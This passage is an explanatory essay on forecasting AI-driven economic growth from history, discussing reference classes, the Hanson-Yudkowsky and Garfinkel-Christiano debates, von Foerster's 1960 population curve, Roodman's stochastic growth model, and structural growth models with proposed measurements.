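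The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argued with Garfinkel in the same discussion, disagrees with that count. He thinks both Europe and China had reached an unprecedented state by 1700, and that China would probably have industrialized within a few centuries of Europe. In his view, surges and collapses lasting a few hundred years are noise around a rising trend.

### Centuries or doublings

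A reference class can also consist of stretches of time, and the estimate then depends on when the count starts. In Hanson's series, foraging began to dominate about two million years ago, and growth has jumped twice in the 20,000 centuries since. Laplace's rule then puts the chance of another jump in the next century at 3/20,002, or about one in 6,700. If the count starts with farming, about 100 centuries ago, the chance is 3/102, or about 3%.

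Christiano prefers to count doublings of output, because he thinks the time between accelerations depends on how fast the economy is already growing. Hanson's table contains roughly 26 doublings of world product, so the chance of a jump during the next one is 3/28, or 11%. At today's pace, four doublings take a little over ninety years. Applying the rule again after each doubling without a jump gives a 35% chance of at least one jump in that time. The chance of a jump in roughly the next century therefore ranges from one in 6,700 to one in three, depending on how one divides up the past.

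Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Any event belongs to many classes, and its probability can change with the class. A fifty-year-old cyclist with asthma has one risk of dying this year as a cyclist and another as an asthmatic. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises under several definitions of probability, including degree of belief, though people often treat it as a difficulty only for those who define probability as a frequency. Part of his answer is that every probability is conditional. On that view, AI has one chance of raising growth given that it is a major technology and another given that it can replace human workers, but no single chance independent of such conditions. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which condition to use when making a decision.

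The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class of cases that has reliable statistics to estimate a probability. For AI, a narrow class such as "inventions that can do most human work" has no past members, and the classes that do have members are very broad.

In some fields, people can test their choice of reference class. An insurer, for example, can group drivers by age, car or district and keep whichever grouping best predicts next year's claims. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that making many predictions at once makes this choice easier, but that statistics alone can't settle it for an individual case. Jumps in world growth come one at a time, thousands of years apart, so nobody can test which class predicts them best.

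### The 2008 dispute over similarity

If people can't choose the class by counting, they have to argue about which similarities matter, as Hanson and Yudkowsky did in 2008. Hanson drew on the distinction that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo made between an inside view, based on the details of a case, and an outside view, based on statistics about similar cases. In his blog post *Outside View of Singularity* (2008), he argued that people trust the inside view too much and forget how quickly errors build up when they reason about details. He told readers to expect excuses for treating AI as an exception, similar to the earlier claim that the old rules didn't apply to internet companies.

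Yudkowsky accepted the outside view for problems drawn from "a barrel of causally similar problems", as building projects arguably are. He thought it failed where the underlying causes change, and he expected them to change with AI.

Hanson answered with the example of a hammer. Someone packing a tool kit cares about its mass and volume, while someone decorating a wall cares about its texture and colour. A hammer and a mask could therefore be alike to the decorator and quite different to the packer, and neither comparison is shallow in itself. He chose the categories of growth economics to analyse AI.

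Yudkowsky objected to the example because a thin ten-foot pin has little mass or volume but won't fit in a tool kit. People see that shape matters too because they picture somebody trying to put the pin in. He concluded that people choose the relevant features by thinking about causes, even when they believe they are only comparing cases. He added that to use one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI "is very nearly to finish your ...". Hanson replied that his own categories suited any largely self-contained system whose capacity depends mainly on knowledge and whose growth feeds back on itself, and that growth economists had tested them for decades.

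Yudkowsky seems right that causes determine which features matter, and Hanson partly concedes this by appealing to growth economics, which is a theory of causes. Economists have good data on how countries grow within the industrial era, but they have only two transitions between growth modes to test their ideas on, with poor data for the first. Their categories are therefore a better guide to how machine workers would affect output than to how often growth modes end.

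Hanson's broader point still holds, because a difference between cases can matter for one question and not another. He noticed that early adopters seemed to gain less of an advantage with each transition, and inferred that no single group would gain overwhelmingly from the next. A reader replied that farming methods were hard to keep secret, whereas a company can keep an AI system's code on its own servers. This difference is a good reason to doubt his inference about who would gain, but it has little bearing on whether AI would raise world growth.

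Yudkowsky also asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes didn't continue. Hanson, who forecast a doubling time of weeks, put the chance that it wouldn't continue "roughly as it has" at between 1/4 and 1/2. So even he gave the pattern only a 50% to 75% chance of continuing, which is still a lot of confidence to base on three speed-ups, one of which compares people with animal brains. Hanson admitted in IEEE Spectrum that his theory was less testable than one in physics, and he said he and Yudkowsky agreed that long-term trends are suggestive, "but not strongly so".

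### Different drivers or one trend

Garfinkel doubts that farming and industry resemble each other, a different objection from Yudkowsky's doubt that AI resembles them. He suggests that human evolution may have sustained growth for most of the foraging era. Farmers raised total output by clearing land, spreading better crops and animals, and building up capital such as draft animals. Industrial economies depend far more on science and organized research. He notes that much of China's growth between about 200 and 1800 seems to have come from new crops, reclaimed land and better markets, and little from machines.

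He also argues from growth in modern countries. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of their history, mainly because of institutions. Evidently a barrier can hold growth down for decades, and growth can surge once the barrier is gone. Perhaps similar barriers held back every country before the industrial revolution. He also finds it hard to explain why industry began in Britain, when China had roughly thirty times as many people, if a larger population is what speeds up growth.

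Garfinkel lists seven features of the farming economy to show how different it was. Most production was agricultural, energy came mainly from plants, and goods and news moved no faster than wind or animals could carry them. Most people were poor, uneducated and unfree. Modern financial and legal institutions were largely missing, hostility to commerce was common, and organized research hardly existed.

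Christiano replies that a long list makes a sudden jump harder to explain. If seven separate things drive growth and each changes at its own time, growth should climb in many small steps. If each change was equally likely to come at any point in the same thousand years, the chance that all seven would fall within two centuries of one another is about one in 2,700. He finds a jump easier to believe for farming, where one change could be enough, than for industry, where he thinks historians have too many explanations. In the farming case, total food is what people find plus what they grow, and growth speeds up when the amount they grow becomes large.

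Garfinkel answers that the seven changes weren't independent. In Allen's account, trade raised the English wages that made labour-saving machines profitable, and jobs in trade and manufacturing encouraged people to learn to read and count. Garfinkel admits that such chains are never fully satisfying, but he thinks people can believe the changes came together even if they don't know why. Christiano says that in that case the list gives no extra reason to expect a jump. His argument is stronger, because a list of differences between two economies doesn't show that one turned into the other quickly. If a chain reaction did link the changes, a jump becomes plausible again, but it would depend on a particular sequence of events that need not recur with AI.

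Researchers also disagree about whether there were two jumps. If growth sped up steadily between farming and industry, the industrial revolution was part of a longer acceleration and not a separate case. Christiano's rough test is to extend later growth rates back in time. If output grew fivefold between the year 1 and 1700, the same pace over the previous ten thousand years would have multiplied it 13,000-fold. That is implausible, so growth must have sped up in between. But if output only doubled between the year 1 and 1500, the same pace over ten thousand years gives about a hundredfold increase, which is plausible and requires no acceleration.

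An error in the population estimate for the year 1 could therefore decide the matter, and the estimates are poor. Garfinkel traced Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Christiano accepts that the data are too noisy to show whether growth was already accelerating. For him, removing them mostly returns the argument to where it started, and there he prefers steady acceleration with noise because it is the simpler model. Garfinkel gives more weight to economic historians, most of whom describe a break. Karnofsky, in *A note on historical economic growth*, calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth. (The statistician's version of this argument, by David Roodman, turns on how to model the noise.)

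### If the causes differ

Differences in cause matter less when there are many cases. A life insurer can predict roughly how many of its customers will die next year, even though they will die of hundreds of different things. But if it had only two deaths on record, one from drowning and one from fever, it could predict very little about the third. If Garfinkel is right about what drove the accelerations from farming and industry, they are like those two deaths, and we can infer very little from them about a third acceleration.

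Christiano's most persuasive reply is that not understanding past accelerations is no reason to expect steady growth. If growth has sped up for reasons nobody can explain, the answer to whether it will speed up again is "maybe, maybe not". He considers this an important change from assuming that the future will resemble the recent past. Garfinkel agrees that simple models may fail because people are very ignorant about long-run growth. The slow growth of the farming era ended even though it had lasted far longer than the past 150 years of steady 2% growth.

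The shifts to farming and to industry, though unlike, are good evidence that the growth rate can change, even after thousands of years, but they give little indication of when. Foraging lasted about two million years and farming about ten thousand, and an average of the two would be meaningless if different things ended them. The two shifts are also a poor guide to the speed of a transition, because farming and industry spread in different ways and AI would spread in yet another.

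The size of past jumps is also misleading because Hanson's list includes only enormous accelerations. The average speed-up on the list is therefore larger than the average of all accelerations. Electricity and computers each raised growth by about a percentage point for a decade or two. A list that included them would imply a much smaller effect from AI.

The two transitions would equally support a forecast that fusion power or genetic engineering, rather than AI, will start the next growth mode. Any reason to expect it from AI in particular has to come from what AI can do, above all whether output can be spent on machines that replace workers.

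## Forecasts from growth models and from fitted curves

A forecaster can fit a curve to past output and extend it, or work out what made output grow and ask whether those causes will continue. Fitting a curve requires only a series of numbers. A structural growth model, which derives the path of output from its causes, requires much more. But it can account for a new cause, such as AI, or for an old one that stops working, as one did in the best-known forecast of this kind.

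### The population curve of 1960

In November 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published their forecast that world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They had collected 24 estimates of population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted the formula

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is almost 1, population doubles each time the remaining time halves. The exact day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*. The real margin of error was five and a half years either way. In Rocha (2026), *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, the argument is that von Foerster never believed in the date and expected society to develop something like a thermostat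 for population.

The formula did well for thirty years. It gives 5.0 billion people for 1990, when there were about 5.3 billion, but nearly 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than 8 billion. Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* that the formula implies population would have been doubling every six months by the end of 2025.

Births stopped rising with income long before the formula's population totals became inaccurate. Bradshaw (2026) finds that the growth rate stopped rising with population during the 1950s and has fallen as population has risen since 1962. The formula needed growth to climb from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 2.7% in 1990, but actual growth peaked at about 2% in the 1960s. Because that peak was higher than the formula required at the time, the actual population moved slightly ahead of the forecast, and the totals stayed close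 for decades after growth began to slow. Anyone tracking birth rates could have spotted the problem much earlier than someone tracking total population.

The three engineers' theory was that people who communicate can work together against nature, so a larger population lives better and grows faster. It is close to the loop Kremer later described, but it left out any reason for families to get smaller.

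### Roodman's curve with random shocks

A more careful version of the same approach comes from Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. It applies to gross world product, and its equation is roughly

growth rate of Y = s · Y^B + δ + random shocks

Y is output, s measures how much of it goes back into growth, and δ, which is usually negative, represents wear and loss. B is the scale effect. Growth is steady if B is zero and hyperbolic, as in Kremer's model, if B is above zero. Roodman estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using estimates going back to 10,000 BC. At that value, doubling the economy raises its growth rate by about 46%.

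The shocks have lasting effects because if an epidemic delays an invention by a century, it also delays whatever people would have built on that invention. The model therefore gives a range of possible futures. The median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a standard error of eight years. The chance that output never becomes infinite is about one in 10^69, which mainly shows that the equation allows almost no other outcome.

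The median date changes only modestly when the oldest figures change. Scaling those figures across the full range of their uncertainty gives medians between 2043 and 2050. Adding three estimates from before 10,000 BC and using yearly figures after 1950 gives a median of 2060. In that version, an economy starting a million years ago has a 98% chance of never taking off. Either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out a lot, and Roodman says the second is surely true. Fitting the same equation to population instead of output moves the median to 2175, because population growth has slowed so much.

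The equation also fits the present badly. Leaving out shocks and wear, the time left before infinity is 1/(B × g), where g is the current growth rate. For 28 years to remain in 2019, the economy would have had to be growing by about 6.5% a year, roughly twice its actual rate. Starting from 3% growth, the same scale effect puts infinity at around 2080. So more than half of the gap between 2047 and today's slower path comes from growth that, according to the equation, should already have happened but didn't.

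The model erred in the opposite direction on the industrial revolution, predicting too little growth. When Roodman fitted it only to data up to 1700, it gave about a one-in-ten chance of output as high as that of 1820. That miss isn't terrible by itself. The bigger problem is that the misses come in runs, which independent shocks shouldn't produce. Output rose higher and higher within the predicted range in 1820, 1870 and 1913, and has fallen lower and lower within it since 1960.

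Roodman doesn't expect infinite output. The equation ignores the limits of nature and how people choose between consuming and investing. In one simulation of a related model, production used up natural resources, and output took off and then crashed to zero. He takes the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than it has seemed over the last two centuries, and thinks it could grow enormously, perhaps through AI, or collapse. That is a reasonable warning against assuming steady growth. It also makes 2047 unsuitable as a date for transformative AI, since the same instability could lead to disaster instead.

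### Errors and equations of motion

Garfinkel had argued against the idea that the growth rate was proportional to output, which is the case where B equals 1. Roodman replied that the hypothesis doesn't require B to equal 1, because any B above zero makes growth accelerate until output becomes infinite. An estimate of 0.55 is evidence against the version Garfinkel criticized but still supports the alarming prediction of accelerating growth.

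He also complained that hardly anyone in this debate states what kind of errors their theory allows. Without such a statement, no data can count against a curve. Suppose someone claims that world population follows an S-curve that flattened out in 1950. Population has kept rising, so the curve is too low in every later year. If they said that errors should be independent of one another, seventy years of errors in the same direction refute the claim. If they said nothing about errors, they can call the difference noise. Hanson chose between two curves that fit almost equally well without giving an error model, so we can't tell whether the difference in fit means anything.

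Roodman also objects to theories in which growth comes in jumps. He knows of no simple equation of motion (a rule that gives the economy's next step from its present state) that produces a series of jumps. Hanson's plain sum of exponential curves can be written as such an equation. But Roodman notes that it implies the growth behind farming and industry was already under way among our ape-like ancestors two million years ago, at levels too small to notice, which is hard to believe as history.

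These are good arguments for Roodman's way of doing statistics, but they don't support his forecast. Stating the errors allowed him to find that his model fails, and he accepts that growth may well have come in jumps. He adds that jumps wouldn't make the future any calmer, because Hanson's sequence also leads towards a singularity if each growth mode is much faster and shorter than the last. Roodman also doubts whether elaborate mathematics is better than verbal argument when the ancient data are this poor.

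### Models that produce an industrial revolution

Economists have built growth models that produce a single jump. According to Roodman, most of these models contain two ways of producing things, and people decide how much effort to put into each.

In *Malthus to Solow* (2002), Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott assume that firms can make the same goods by an old method that needs land or by a new one that doesn't. Both methods improve steadily. At first the new one produces too little to pay even a subsistence wage, so nobody uses it. Improvements in the old method let the population grow, and wages stay the same. Once the new method produces enough to pay that wage, firms adopt it. It needs no land, so population growth no longer holds wages down, and incomes start to rise.

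A simple case without capital shows how this can look like a sudden break. Suppose a worker needs one bushel a day to live, and the new method yields a twentieth of a bushel but improves by 1% a year. Nobody uses it for 300 years, and then it takes over. Because the method adds nothing to output during those 300 years, no curve fitted to the output figures could have predicted the change.

Nobody can measure how fast a method is improving before anyone uses it. Hansen and Prescott set the new method's pace of improvement to match modern growth, so their model explains how steady progress could cause an abrupt change, but it doesn't independently predict when the change would happen.

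The switch from workers to machines in Jones and Tonetti's model applies well to AI. Firms switch once machines become as cheap as workers, and this time some of the progress toward that point is visible beforehand. If a person does a job for $400, and an AI system can do it for $6,400 at a price that halves every year, firms would switch in four years.

Two other assumptions of the model don't fit AI. The model's new method improves at a fixed rate whatever anyone does, whereas AI improves faster when companies spend more on it. The model also assumes that the old and new methods make identical goods, so one can replace the other completely, but an AI system that can do nine-tenths of a job still needs a person to do the rest.

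Oded Galor and David Weil (2000) built a model that also explains why births fell. In it, technology improves faster when there are more people and they are better educated. Parents choose how many children to have and how much schooling to give them. While technology barely changes, schooling is of little use, so parents have more children as they get richer. The larger population gradually speeds up technological progress. Eventually technology changes fast enough to make schooling worthwhile, and parents switch to having fewer, better-educated children. Education then keeps technology improving even as population growth slows.

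Galor and Weil's model includes the switch to smaller families, which the 1960 curve lacked, but they published it after birth rates had been falling for decades. We can't know whether they would have included the switch if they had been writing in 1960.

The feedback between researchers and technology also applies to AI, but schooling doesn't, because companies can copy a trained model. More importantly, the population loop weakened because richer parents wanted fewer children, and richer companies have no obvious reason to want fewer AI workers. Companies might run short of chips, electricity or customers, but the history of birth rates is little help in predicting when that would happen.

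### A model with AI inside it

Cunningham and colleagues derived their condition for self-sustaining acceleration from a model with three steps. First, human researchers and existing AI systems improve AI software. Second, better software and computing power for training produce more capable AI. Third, more capable AI raises output in the wider economy. Fuller versions add training data and the chips needed to run experiments and the AI systems that do research. In these versions, higher output also funds more chips and data.

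A growth model can trace how a shortage affects the rest of the system. If companies ran out of good training data, for example, their software might keep getting more efficient while the AI stopped getting more capable, because the link between the two had weakened. A fitted curve would show capability levelling off, but not whether more data, more chips or more researchers would help.

Researchers can also measure some of the steps separately. For example, training a model to predict text as well as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, took 700 times less effort by 2026, or about 2.5 times less each year. This evidence is far more reliable than a guess about income in 5000 BC. But it covers seven years in which spending on AI was rising very fast, so it may be a poor guide to what happens when spending levels off.

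### Why the predictions differ

| Forecast | Method | Prediction | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Fitted curve | World output doubling within weeks, probably starting this century | Past speed-ups repeat |
| Roodman | Fitted curve with shocks | Infinite output, median year 2047 | Growth keeps rising with output |
| Jones and Tonetti, slower scenario | Growth model | 2.5% growth in 2075 | Automation continues at its past pace |
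| Jones and Tonetti, faster scenario | Growth model | Nearly 10% growth in 2040 | All machines improve like computers |
| Davidson, Halperin and colleagues | Growth model | Infinite output within six years of automating software research and 5% of other work | Feedback outweighs the difficulty of finding ideas |

The three predictions from growth models differ as much as the two from fitted curves. Jones and Tonetti get very different results from a single model. Most of the disagreement is about how well machines substitute for people, how fast they take over tasks, and how productive research is.

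A rough formula shows how the first two interact. Suppose the tasks that machines do cost nothing and workers move to whatever tasks are left. If machines take over a share a of the remaining human tasks each year, output per person grows at about

a / (1 − σ)

where σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below one. With σ at 0.3 and a at 1.7%, the past rate in Jones and Tonetti's data, growth is 2.4%. At the computer industry's 4%, growth is 5.7%. If σ is 0.75 instead, the same two rates of automation give 6.8% and 16%. All four numbers describe an economy in which people remain necessary, and the highest is more than six times the lowest.

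Returns to research determine whether growth settles at a steady rate or keeps rising. If research effort grows by 10% a year, the American estimate of 0.32 for λ/β gives steady knowledge growth of 3.2%, while the estimate of 1.89 for language models gives about 19%. People who accept the same equations can therefore forecast very different growth, depending on whether they think AI research resembles ordinary industrial research or recent work on language models.

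### Are the growth models better grounded?

A growth model that names its causes is easier to dispute than a fitted curve, because a critic can point to the link that seems wrong. But economists choose its equations too, sometimes to get a sensible-looking answer. Sandberg observes in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that economists who publish growth models usually seem to choose equations for knowledge that rule out explosive growth. One pair he discusses counted a model as plausible only if knowledge can't become infinite in finite time. That condition is reasonable as physics, but it is circular as a reason to expect slow growth, because an economy could speed up enormously for decades before some other limit stopped it.

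Roodman shows that in a standard model where output feeds back into every input, including population and technology, steady growth almost never happens, and the economy either shrinks or explodes. Textbook models grow steadily because their builders assume that some input, usually labour or technology, grows at a fixed rate set outside the model. In two of Roodman's simulations, the economies start almost alike, with their scarcer inputs at 0.03117 and 0.03107. The first explodes in about 1800 and the second decays. The model can show what could happen, but it cannot reliably predict when, because a difference of a third of one per cent in a starting value can change the outcome.

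Many of the estimates come from times without AI, and they vary with the period. Roodman's scale effect implies that money put into improving technology has brought roughly constant returns over twelve thousand years. American data since 1930 imply that when knowledge doubles, a given amount of research spending produces only an eighth as much new knowledge. Roodman's model economy would still explode with the American figure, because its population and capital grow with output. Real population no longer grows with output, so whether AI workers would take its place matters more than which estimate of research returns is right.

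Even the shape of productivity growth is in dispute. Growth economists normally assume that productivity, the A in the growth formula, rises by a steady percentage. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Callum Jones (not the Charles Jones of the weak-link models), López-Salido and Philippon (2026) find that it rises by a steady amount. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has gained about 0.025 every year since. That was 2.5% growth at first, but sixty years later productivity was 2.5 times as high, so the same gain was only 1%. On this account, the productivity slowdown seemed mysterious only because economists expected growth to continue at a steady percentage.

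Steady percentage growth and steady gains, which follow a straight line, were each used to make repeated ten-year forecasts of American productivity from 1890 onwards. The typical error was 0.40 with percentage growth and 0.26 with the straight line. Even with an initial confidence of 90% in percentage growth, the evidence from after the 1960s shifted nearly all confidence to the straight line. The straight line also did better in all but one of the 23 countries with suitable data.

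Jones and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out a gentler upward curve, so their evidence against steady percentage growth is stronger than their evidence for a perfectly straight line. The yearly gain also rose in about 1830 and again in about 1930, and neither a straight line nor a gentler curve would have predicted the second rise. AI could cause another, and a forecast that extends the present line would miss it.

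Their finding is a problem for growth models, but it doesn't remove the case for an acceleration. In the earlier example, machines do all the work and growth starts at 2.5% a year. If productivity improves by 2.5% a year, growth reaches 30% after about 62 years. If productivity instead improves by the same amount each year, starting from the same pace, growth takes about 147 years to reach 30%. Growth speeds up in both cases because machines replace workers.

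More data may not settle the question quickly. Robert Solow had forty years of American figures when he studied productivity in 1957, and Jones and colleagues find that he could hardly have distinguished the two shapes from them, partly because the rise in about 1930 came in the middle of the period. If AI causes another change in the trend, economists could have the same difficulty.

### Measurements that would separate the models

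The assumption about substitution is probably the easiest of the disputed ones to test, because AI prices fall so quickly. If the price of having AI do some kind of work halves relative to wages, and the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is 0.3, firms use about 23% more AI relative to labour, and their relative spending on it falls by more than a third. With an elasticity of 3, relative use rises eightfold and relative spending fourfold. Researchers would need to track particular kinds of work, such as translation or bookkeeping, and adjust for improvements in quality. Total spending on AI isn't enough, since it also rises when companies build data centres for expected demand.

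Researchers could measure the speed of automation by asking the same firms about the same list of tasks every year. This would be much more reliable than asking ChatGPT to reconstruct the 1950s. In five years, machines would take over about 8% of the remaining human tasks at the past rate, or about 18% at the computer industry's rate. A decent survey could detect that difference.

Only AI companies can supply the best evidence on research. Cunningham and colleagues most want to know how fast software efficiency is growing inside the companies, how they divide research spending between people, data, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produces. They think companies could publish such figures without revealing much sensitive information. The split in spending would be especially helpful because, if a company spends more and more on experiments while its AI researchers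 get cheaper, experiments are probably limiting its research.

The fitted curves also need a date by which they can be tested. For output to become infinite in 2047 with a scale effect of 0.55, the world economy would have to be growing by about 11% a year in 2030. If it is still growing by 3% then, the 2047 date is wrong. Anyone could refit the curve and get a later date, so it would be better to decide now how many such revisions are acceptable.

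The 1960 forecast also suggests which figure to watch in the meantime. Population kept rising for decades after families began to shrink, and spending on chips could likewise keep rising after the loop between output and AI workers had weakened. The figure most like the birth rate is how much a dollar's worth of chips earns doing work people would pay for.
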